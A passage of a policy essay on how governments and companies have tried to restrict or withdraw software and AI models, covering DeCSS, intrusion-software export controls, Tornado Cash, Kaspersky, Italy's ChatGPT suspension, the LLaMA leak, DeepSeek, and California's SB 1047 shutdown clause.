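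The film studios did much better against a company that sold its software. 321 Studios, a Missouri firm, sold DVD-copying programs in shops. A federal judge banned the programs in February 2004 under the same statute, and the firm closed that August. It had needed shops, payments and a legal address, but a free program on hundreds of websites needs none of these. People could still copy DVDs, but they had to find a free tool, as foreigners in the 1990s had to find PGP.

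### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries, including the United States and most of Europe, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The agreement is not binding, and each member puts the list into its own law. In December 2013 the group added products for making, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to the list. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) defines this as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also take or change data, or make the device follow outside instructions.

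The members were thinking of companies that sold spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. A spyware company has a sales office, contracts, and customers who expect support, so it has good reason to apply for export licences. The drafters left intrusion software itself off the list so that security researchers could keep exchanging samples of it. But they included the technical knowledge needed to develop it, which covered much of what researchers tell one another.

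In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule to carry out the agreement in the United States. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, the draft would have required Americans to get a licence in most cases before sharing such knowledge with a foreign person. The deemed export rule would have extended this requirement to foreign colleagues in the same office.

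The draft would have discouraged the safer way of reporting a software flaw, which is to send the details privately to the engineers who can fix it. For example, a researcher in Boston might find a flaw in a web browser made in Norway and write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take over a computer. Under the draft, she might have had to wait for a licence before sending the exploit and an explanation to the browser's engineers so they could fix the flaw. She would not have needed a licence to post the same material on a public website, where criminals could read it before the flaw was fixed, because published material is exempt.

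Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the draft was too broad and too vague. The bureau had tried to clarify the rule in a list of questions and answers, but Bratus (2015) thought the answers solved neither problem. He said the rule would directly affect his work and argued that it would harm American companies that defend computer networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had built the DES-breaking machine, compared the draft with Britain's rules. Those rules covered neither the reporting of flaws nor fuzzing, a standard method of finding flaws by feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. EFF concluded that the American wording could cover both.

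Privacy International, a British campaign group that wanted controls on spyware, thought researchers were misreading the proposal. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), the group pointed to the bureau's clarification and maintained that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. Officials may well have intended that, but a researcher who faces criminal penalties has to go by the text of a rule, and cannot be sure that a later official will read it as generously.

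The uncertainty had already led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw in September 2015 from a contest in Tokyo, where it had paid people for finding flaws in phones and reported the flaws to the manufacturers. Japan had adopted its own version of the controls, and the company decided that moving information about the flaws across borders was too complicated.

Early in 2016 the US government dropped the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar members for better wording. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt two activities from the controls on technical knowledge. The first was vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The researcher in Boston could now write to Norway about a flaw without a licence. The second was cyber incident response, which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people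 responsible for dealing with it. The members also exempted software that only delivers updates, and narrowed the controls on equipment for spyware to products that command and control it.

BIS published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send the listed products to most countries without a licence. Exports to government customers in countries such as China and Russia usually still need one. Security researchers had fewer complaints this time, partly because the bureau had listened to their concerns over the previous six years.

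The controls' effect on the spyware trade is hard to determine because BIS keeps individual licence applications confidential. A leak in July 2015, while the bureau was still collecting comments on its first draft, shows one limit. Someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and put about 400 gigabytes of its files online, including its product's source code. Within days, criminals were using software flaws from the files. Italy later revoked the company's general export licence, which could stop sales but could not remove the leaked files from circulation.

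### Tornado Cash

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency network that keeps a public record of every payment. Tornado Cash lets its users hide where their money came from. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 1 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), into a pool and later withdraws the same sum to a new address. If a thousand people have each paid in 1 ETH, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which of them made a particular withdrawal, but if only one person has, the observer can be certain who it was.

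Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum network, where anyone can run them. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change these programs. About 7,500 computers around the world keep Ethereum's records, so nobody could delete Tornado Cash without altering Ethereum.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which banned Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. The total included at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*.

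The best evidence on what followed comes from *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere. It used Ethereum's records from January 2020 to December 2023, which show every deposit and withdrawal, and found that average weekly transactions fell by 72 per cent after the announcement.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
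|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Cryptocurrency prices also slumped in 2022, and these averages do not correct for that, but use dropped straight after the announcement. The main Tornado Cash websites had gone down. Someone who knew how could still run the smart contracts directly, but most users had relied on the websites. Some large exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, began blocking payments connected with the service.

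The effect on privacy was less clear. A pool hides its users better the more money other people leave in it. On average, the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ETH held more after the sanctions than before, but the 100 ETH pool, which had contained most of the money, held less. The changes in the study add up to a net loss of about 1,960 ETH across the four pools. The comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the earlier period includes months in 2020 when the service was new and its pools were still filling.

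The loss in the largest pool probably mattered most to the thieves the Treasury had in mind. At $3,000 per ETH, roughly the price in the spring of 2022, a thief with $455 million would need about 1,500 deposits of 100 ETH in the largest pool, or 1.5 million deposits in the smallest, at a time when the whole service handled 307 deposits a week. The small pools could still serve someone who wanted to hide a payment from acquaintances.

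### The companies that assembled the blocks

Ethereum records every transaction in a batch called a block. Specialised companies called builders assemble most blocks, and other participants, called proposers, choose among them. Brownworth and colleagues found that twelve builders accounted for 79 per cent of blocks, so the network had something close to a chokepoint, although it was designed without a centre.

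For the first year of the sanctions, most of the large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. It was unclear whether the sanctions applied to them, and six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury over whether it could sanction a program. On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled for the Treasury. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had begun to leave the transactions out. Among the twelve large builders, Titan Builder then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that still went through.

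The service still worked because a user needs only one willing builder, though the study calls its position precarious. Titan made 10.6 per cent of Ethereum's blocks between February and December 2023, and the network adds a block every 12 seconds, so a user relying on Titan waited nine or ten blocks on average, or just under two minutes. Refusals by companies that made nearly nine-tenths of the blocks therefore caused a short delay. If Titan had also refused, users would have been left with only small builders.

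Money doesn't seem to explain why some participants kept including Tornado Cash transactions in their blocks, since those blocks earned 15 to 23 per cent less in the fees that users pay for priority. According to the study, these participants objected to censorship on principle. Some may also have thought that the sanctions did not apply to them, or may not have bothered to filter their blocks.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the Texas ruling that had upheld the sanctions. The statute let the Treasury block property in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. It noted that even the North Korean thieves could still use the contracts while the sanctions were in force. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in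 March 2025, two years and seven months after adding it.

Prosecutors had more success against the software's developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. These cases may deter other programmers, but neither man could have switched off Tornado Cash even if a judge had ordered it.

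### Kaspersky

An antivirus program compares the files on a computer with descriptions of known malicious software, called signatures. Its maker has to send out new signatures constantly. A copy that no longer gets them keeps running, but it misses more and more malicious software.

In June 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security banned Kaspersky from supplying antivirus software to Americans. The bureau was worried that the Russian government could use the company to spy on American computers or put malicious software on them. Its *Final Determination* (2024) rests on a 2019 executive order about the security of foreign information technology rather than on export controls, because the software was coming into the country. The bureau described the ban as the first of its kind.

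From 20 July Kaspersky could not make new agreements with American customers. From 29 September it could not send updates to existing ones. On that date it also had to stop running the Kaspersky Security Network, its cloud service, in the United States or on any American's equipment, according to Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm. The ban also covered products that other companies sold under their own names with Kaspersky's software inside.

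The Bureau of Industry and Security did not ask anyone to uninstall the software. People who kept using it faced no legal penalty but did so at their own risk, and the Bureau said it had allowed updates to continue until September to give customers time to find a replacement. The government therefore never had to find out which computers had the program. It dealt with one company, which knew its customers and could reach their machines.

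Kaspersky arranged for Pango, an American company, to take over about a million customers in the United States with an antivirus program called UltraAV. Kaspersky told them about the change by email in early September. Later that month, it used its access to customers' Windows computers to replace its own program with UltraAV without asking, which surprised many of them. Some said that UltraAV came back after they had uninstalled it. Users of Macs and phones had to install the new program themselves.

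So the software disappeared from many private computers, which no American judge had managed with DeCSS. BIS had ordered only an end to sales and updates, but Kaspersky removed the software in order to hand over its customers. The episode also showed that the bureau's concern had some basis, because Kaspersky could put a program on its customers' computers that they had not chosen, although this one came from an American firm.

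### Where the chokepoints were

The orders differed less in how strict they were than in what the software needed after somebody had installed it.

| Software | What it needed to stay useful | Who had to comply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS | Nothing | Owners of particular websites | Copies stayed easy to find |
| Commercial spyware | Support and newly found flaws | Exporters | Effect on sales unknown; research suffered |
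| Tornado Cash | The Ethereum network | Americans, exchanges, block builders | Use fell by 72 per cent; the program did not change |
| Kaspersky antivirus | Frequent updates | Kaspersky | Updates ended; many copies removed |

The Kaspersky ban worked best because antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates from its maker, and because the maker was a business that obeyed the order. DeCSS did one fixed job and needed no ongoing support. It became less useful only as better programs replaced it, which did not help the studios. 321 Studios could no longer sell its copying programs, but its customers could also keep using the ones they had already bought.

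The Tornado Cash figures are the most useful for judging an order that leaves every copy in place. Most users left when the websites went down and exchanges became harder to deal with, although the program worked as before. That is a large effect for an order that deleted nothing, but it is weak evidence of the effect on determined thieves, because the users who left were probably those who needed the service least. The shrinking of the 100 ETH pool may have helped the Treasury against such thieves, but the Treasury had not planned for that and could not rely on it.

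Wording also mattered. The block builders changed course after a court ruling, although neither the software nor the penalties had changed, which suggests that many companies will comply once they are sure an order applies to them. The draft rule on intrusion software left researchers whom officials did not mean to restrict unsure whether they were exempt. People who study AI models faced the same difficulty in 2026.

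A downloaded AI model is more like DeCSS than antivirus software, because its weights work the same a year later and don't rely on signatures that go out of date. But where people rent the chips to run it, the chips' owners could restrict its use, as exchanges and block builders did with Tornado Cash, if nearly all of them refuse to run it.

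## The first suspended chatbots and the first leaked model, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority suspended OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which was available there again by the end of April. That same March, Meta lost control of the weights of its language model LLaMA and never regained it. Two years later, regulators had to deal with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that ran a chatbot on its own servers and had also published the weights for anyone to download.

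### Italy suspends ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU's AI law, with its powers to withdraw or recall AI systems, came later. On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT suffered a data breach, and ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data. Its main objection was that it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the models, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023).

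The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Formally, it only limited what the company could do with the personal data of people in Italy. But a chatbot cannot answer people without handling what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

A website can usually estimate a visitor's country from their IP address, so OpenAI could block users in Italy and keep serving everyone else. Anthropic could not do the same in June 2026, because the order it received depended on users' nationality, not their location.

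On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its managers spoke to the commissioners by video. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. It had to publish an explanation of how it trained its models on people's data, and let people object to this use even if they had never used ChatGPT. People also had to be able to get false information the chatbot produced about them corrected or, where the technology did not allow this, have their data erased. OpenAI also had to ask users in Italy for their age. By 15 May it had to run an information campaign in the Italian media, and by the end of September it had to start introducing a proper system of age checks.

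None of the conditions required OpenAI to train a new model. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the main deadline. OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give EU citizens a new form for keeping their data out of training, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

The Garante kept investigating and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not carrying out the media campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the fine in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European base. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *How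 Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules. The case also did not concern the 2023 suspension.

The Garante could still appeal when the ruling came out. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the suspension led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check within weeks. The fine took another year and a half and has so far produced nothing.

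### What the ban did to programmers

The ban came suddenly and applied only in Italy, so economists could use it to measure what people lose when a government takes an AI service away. Three weeks after it began, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first attempt, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They compared the public activity of 1,786 users in Italy on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with that of 6,407 users in Austria and France, who still had ChatGPT.

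They used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how Italian output changed from the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the first Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in Austria and France over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that happened in all three countries, such as the approach of Easter. The method assumes that, without the ban, Italian output would have changed in the same way as output in the other two countries.

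Their preferred measure of output was whether a programmer had published a release that day, meaning a version of a program ready for other people to install. Users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile had about a 2.4 per cent chance of doing so on a given day. The ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

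Kreitmeir and Raschky summarised this as a fall of around 50 per cent in the output of Italian developers, which is much too broad. About 54 per cent of the Italians in the sample listed an organisation, or some 960 people. The fall was therefore about

960 people × 0.012 × 2 days = 23 releases,

counting no more than one per person per day. The same programmers showed no significant change in their total activity on GitHub, in a broader measure of output, or in how much code they submitted. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change in anything the study measured.

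The study also looked at how Italians got round the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. Over the week, they averaged about 21 points higher than expected. Tor, a free network that hides where its users are, has unlisted entry points called bridges, which are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise. Italian use of bridges rose by about a tenth, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed.

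Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost two days finding a way round the block. That is possible, but the data cannot show that the people searching for VPNs were the programmers who stopped publishing releases, or that they reached ChatGPT. The Google figure measures how popular a topic is compared with other searches in the same country, not how many people searched for it.

A year later the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a much larger sample. It found that the ban had no significant overall effect on how much Italians produced, whereas the earlier paper had reported a general collapse in output. Italians did close fewer issues, which are entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The chance of closing one on a given day was about 1.4 per cent, and the ban reduced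 it by almost half a percentage point.

Surprisingly, less experienced users, defined in the study as those who had joined GitHub since 2017, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were slightly more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the evidence for greater output was weak, but the rise in accepted changes held up. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's answers about code often contained errors that beginners could not recognise. They admit that it may simply have distracted them.

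Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) thought a few days were too short to judge software development, because people plan, write, test and revise software over weeks. In *Beyond Code*, they followed programmers for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after it, and found a moderate loss. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer programming languages that were new to them during the ban.

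| Study | GitHub users | Compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after, then three more | Releases by users with an organisation halved for two days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No significant overall change in output |
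| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output 6.4 per cent lower during the ban |

The results in the last two rows are compatible, because the 2024 paper measured whether people produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they produced each week. A loss over four weeks is still surprising, since Italians had time to install a VPN. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that VPNs and rival chatbots made little difference to their results.

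The ban probably reduced Italian programmers' output by a few per cent. All three papers cover only public projects. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as programmers type, remained available throughout, so the papers measured the loss of one tool rather than of AI in general. Programmers also rely on AI much more now than they did in early 2023, so a similar suspension today would presumably reduce output more. None of the studies measured whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose.

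### The LLaMA leak

Meta intended to share LLaMA only with researchers. *Runaway LLaMA* says that on 24 February 2023 Meta offered the model to people at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Approved applicants received the weights themselves, so Meta depended on every one of them to keep the files private.

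On 3 March somebody posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. This was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to a Vice report in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to one another. BitTorrent needs no central server, so there was no single company Meta could ask to remove the file. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

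Copies soon appeared on GitHub and on Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, which could not reach the copies on private computers. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest LLaMA model took up

65,000,000,000 parameters × 16 bits = 130 gigabytes,

which a line carrying one gigabit per second can send in about 17 minutes. The smallest model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, needed only 3.5 gigabytes.

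About a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the small model on an ordinary laptop. A few days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the small model that followed instructions much better than the original. They had trained it for less than $600 on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Stanford soon took down the website where people could try Alpaca, citing costs and the model's mistakes. But the team had published its examples and training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could make their own version.

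Some of this work would have happened without the leak, since Meta was already giving the weights to researchers. The leak made the weights available to everyone else, including people Meta had turned down and people who had never applied.

Meta was in a fairly good position to limit the damage. It knew within days that the weights were out, could see where people were posting them, and had lawyers and a licence to rely on. No government was involved. I know of no sign that Meta got the copies back, and in practice it gave up the restriction in July 2023, when it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. The original LLaMA is now far behind current models and mostly of historical interest.

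### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. People downloaded its chatbot app millions of times within days, according to the Garante's (2026) review of 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

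When officials checked on 30 January, the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked for people who already had an account. The Garante decided that DeepSeek was clearly offering a service to people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the reasons, including that DeepSeek stored the data in China, published its privacy policy only in English, and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

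The Garante used the same legal power against DeepSeek as it had against OpenAI, but DeepSeek did not block Italian users. Weeks later its website was still available in Italy, and people who had already installed the app could still use it, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation. Italian law did not let it require providers to block the site, though they did have to block sites for pirated football and illegal betting. The association, which did not include the largest providers, said it was willing to talk but did not block the site.

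The Garante had also lacked this power in 2023, but had not needed it because OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI was selling subscriptions and had just set up a subsidiary in Ireland, so it had good reason to keep good relations with European regulators. DeepSeek had no office in Europe and told the Garante that it was not interested in the Italian market.

In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum described the Italian ban as still in force and the service as effectively excluded from the country. The order may well have kept new users away by removing the service from app stores, but "excluded" seems too strong given Longo's account, at least for 2025.

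South Korea's pause on DeepSeek was narrower, covering only new downloads of the app. The app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores on the evening of 15 February 2025, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had found problems with how the company handled data, and DeepSeek agreed to pause downloads while it dealt with them. The website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, according to AI Apps' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025).

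The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission when it launched in Korea, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a 72-day suspension. DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported. Users could now refuse to let the company transfer their data to businesses in China and the United States, according to Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek AI service reopens to South Korean users after suspension* (2025).

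The Korean suspension therefore affected only people who did not yet have the app and did not think of using the website. It did little to stop Koreans from using DeepSeek, but it worked reasonably well at getting the company to change its practices, because the company wanted to be back in the app stores.

### The weights stayed available

Throughout both episodes, anyone in Italy or South Korea could download R1's weights. The full model was too large for a home computer, but DeepSeek had also published smaller ones, and cloud companies outside China sold access to the full one.

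The regulators were worried about personal data going to DeepSeek, and a person who runs the weights on their own machine sends DeepSeek nothing. An Italian firm could download the model and use it without sending its documents to China, so for a privacy regulator the open weights were close to a solution. The same orders would have done little for a regulator worried about what the model could do, such as help someone write malicious software.

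Other governments restricted DeepSeek only on equipment they owned. By February 2025 Taiwan, Australia and the US states of New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned the app from government devices, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools and other companies' applications built on its technology from all their hardware, as Kitson (2026) reported in *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek*. The instruction covers products that run the open weights without any connection to DeepSeek, so it goes further than removing an app. American proposals would also restrict Chinese open-weight models outside government machines.

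No government tried to retrieve LLaMA or R1, so these cases do not prove that retrieval is impossible. But Meta failed to retrieve LLaMA when the model had been out of its control for only a week, and far more people had copies of R1 from the start.

The suspensions of ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek's app in South Korea were useful to regulators mainly because regulators could offer to lift them in return for changes. OpenAI accepted nine conditions to restore ChatGPT in Italy, and DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy to return to the Korean app stores. Once a model's weights are in circulation, a regulator has nothing comparable to offer, because people who hold copies, as they do of LLaMA, can run the model without anyone restoring their access.

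## Withdrawal powers written into AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Italy's regulator suspended ChatGPT under a privacy law the EU adopted in 2016. From 2023, officials and legislators wrote rules specifically for large AI models, and had to decide what a developer should do about copies it no longer holds. California's legislators started with a duty that seemed to cover every copy, then narrowed it to the developer's own copies.

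### California's shutdown clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It was aimed at models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, which was more than any model had used at the time. Later drafts limited it to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million.

In April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to build the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model it covered. The bill defined this as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer and storage device in a person's custody, control or possession. A derivative could be an exact copy, a modified copy, or the model combined with other software. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also order the developer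 to delete the weights.

The draft did not make clear whose computers it covered, because "a person" could mean the developer or anyone with a copy of the model. This hardly mattered for a hosted model, but a developer planning to publish weights had to consider whether it needed a way to disable the file on strangers' machines. Such a switch is hard to make reliable because anyone who holds the file can edit it.

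Wiener answered in May that the shutdown duty applied only while no one but the developer had the model. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), he described the provision as "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers". That was true but awkward for a safety bill, because a developer could escape the duty by releasing the model to the public.

The next draft tried to define this exception by excluding models obtained under a licence that the owner granted without discretion or separate negotiation, meaning an open licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was difficult to interpret and did not go far enough. It wanted liability to rest with users who intended harm, arguing that a developer could not foresee or block every use.

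In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection redefined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains that developers could put the shutdown switch in the hardware that trained or ran the model. The committee assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The new definition still did not specify who had to control the original model. The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August limited the duty to models the developer controlled.

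The committee also closed a loophole for developers. The earlier draft had exempted derivatives from most of the bill and counted an exact copy as a derivative, so a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines, and argued that the copy was exempt.

### What the bill offered instead

For open weights, the final bill relied mainly on restricting release. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

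A developer would have found this hard to judge, because other people can retrain a published model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every modified version. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, which may be wrong, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

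The bill placed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to retrain a covered model. A person could therefore have downloaded such a model, cheaply removed its safeguards and run it at home, and the bill would not have required anyone to be able to switch it off.

The bill did reach some of these copies through the companies that rent out computers. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down any machines that a customer was using to train or run models. But this applied only to customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. Suppose a firm rented 32 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of a leading AI chip in 2024. To reach the threshold it would need

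10^26 ÷ (32 × 10^15) ≈ 3.1 billion seconds,

or about 99 years. The duty would have covered a customer building a new frontier model, but not a small group running a downloaded one.

Wiener's August amendments also removed shutdown and deletion from the list of court remedies. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this brought the bill closer to existing California law, which allows an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction or any other relief a judge thought appropriate, so a court could probably have ordered a shutdown.

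Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention the shutdown clause, so the veto is not evidence that the clause was unworkable.

### The case for waiting

Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had advised the federal government not to restrict open weights yet. President Biden had requested the advice in his October 2023 executive order on AI.

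NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) acknowledges that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them. Its example is Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that had spread LLaMA. NTIA thought takedown requests would work better for large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

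Although this seems to support stopping dangerous releases in advance, NTIA held back because it considered only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of other technology, including closed models. Suppose a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Withholding its weights would prevent very little if an attacker could get the same help from a search engine or a hosted chatbot. It would prevent much more if other sources were worse, or if the chatbot's host would notice the questions and close the account.

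NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would make the evidence harder to collect, because researchers learn about these models by using them.

NTIA acknowledged that proof of a risk might appear only after developers had built or released a model that posed it. It proposed using closed models as a warning. NTIA's *Recommendations* defines a "policymaking runway" as the time between the leading closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining the same one. NTIA said officials should choose measurable signs of each risk, decide beforehand what level would worry them, and prepare a response. If a closed model reached that level, they could act before an open one did.

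If a closed model gained some ability in January and open models followed in October, officials would have nine months to respond. The American rule on intrusion software took more than eight years. Nine months would therefore help only a government that already had its tests and legal powers in place, and NTIA said that the US government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The plan also assumes that closed models gain such abilities before open ones do, and that other countries would support the restrictions.

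A test of marginal risk can also miss gradual increases. Each new open model may add only a little risk to the one before it, so every release in a long series could pass while the total risk grew a great deal. Setting fixed thresholds in advance would reduce this problem, if officials did not keep changing them.

NTIA said that once a threshold was crossed, the government could forbid all public access to a model, allow only hosted access, or make download platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. It suggested that export law might provide the authority, but did not examine the question in detail. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, used export law against two models whose weights Anthropic had never published.

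### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also covered "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights" (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold as in SB 1047. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights to much of the world. BIS had to show only that a model's training had passed the threshold, not that the model was dangerous.

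Counting operations is simple, but the number goes out of date. NTIA had pointed out a similar problem with counting parameters, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat its older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several tests.

The rule's new entry did not control models whose weights were freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. This was consistent with the general exemption for published software. BIS also made the threshold adjustable, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. This was meant to exclude closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, since a foreigner who could download a better model would gain nothing from them.

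That was a sensible use of marginal risk, but it produced the same oddity as the draft rule on intrusion software. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner under a strict contract, but not to publish them for anyone in the world to download. This gap probably didn't matter much, because a firm that has spent over $100 million training a model and charges for access to it has little reason to give it away to avoid applying for a licence.

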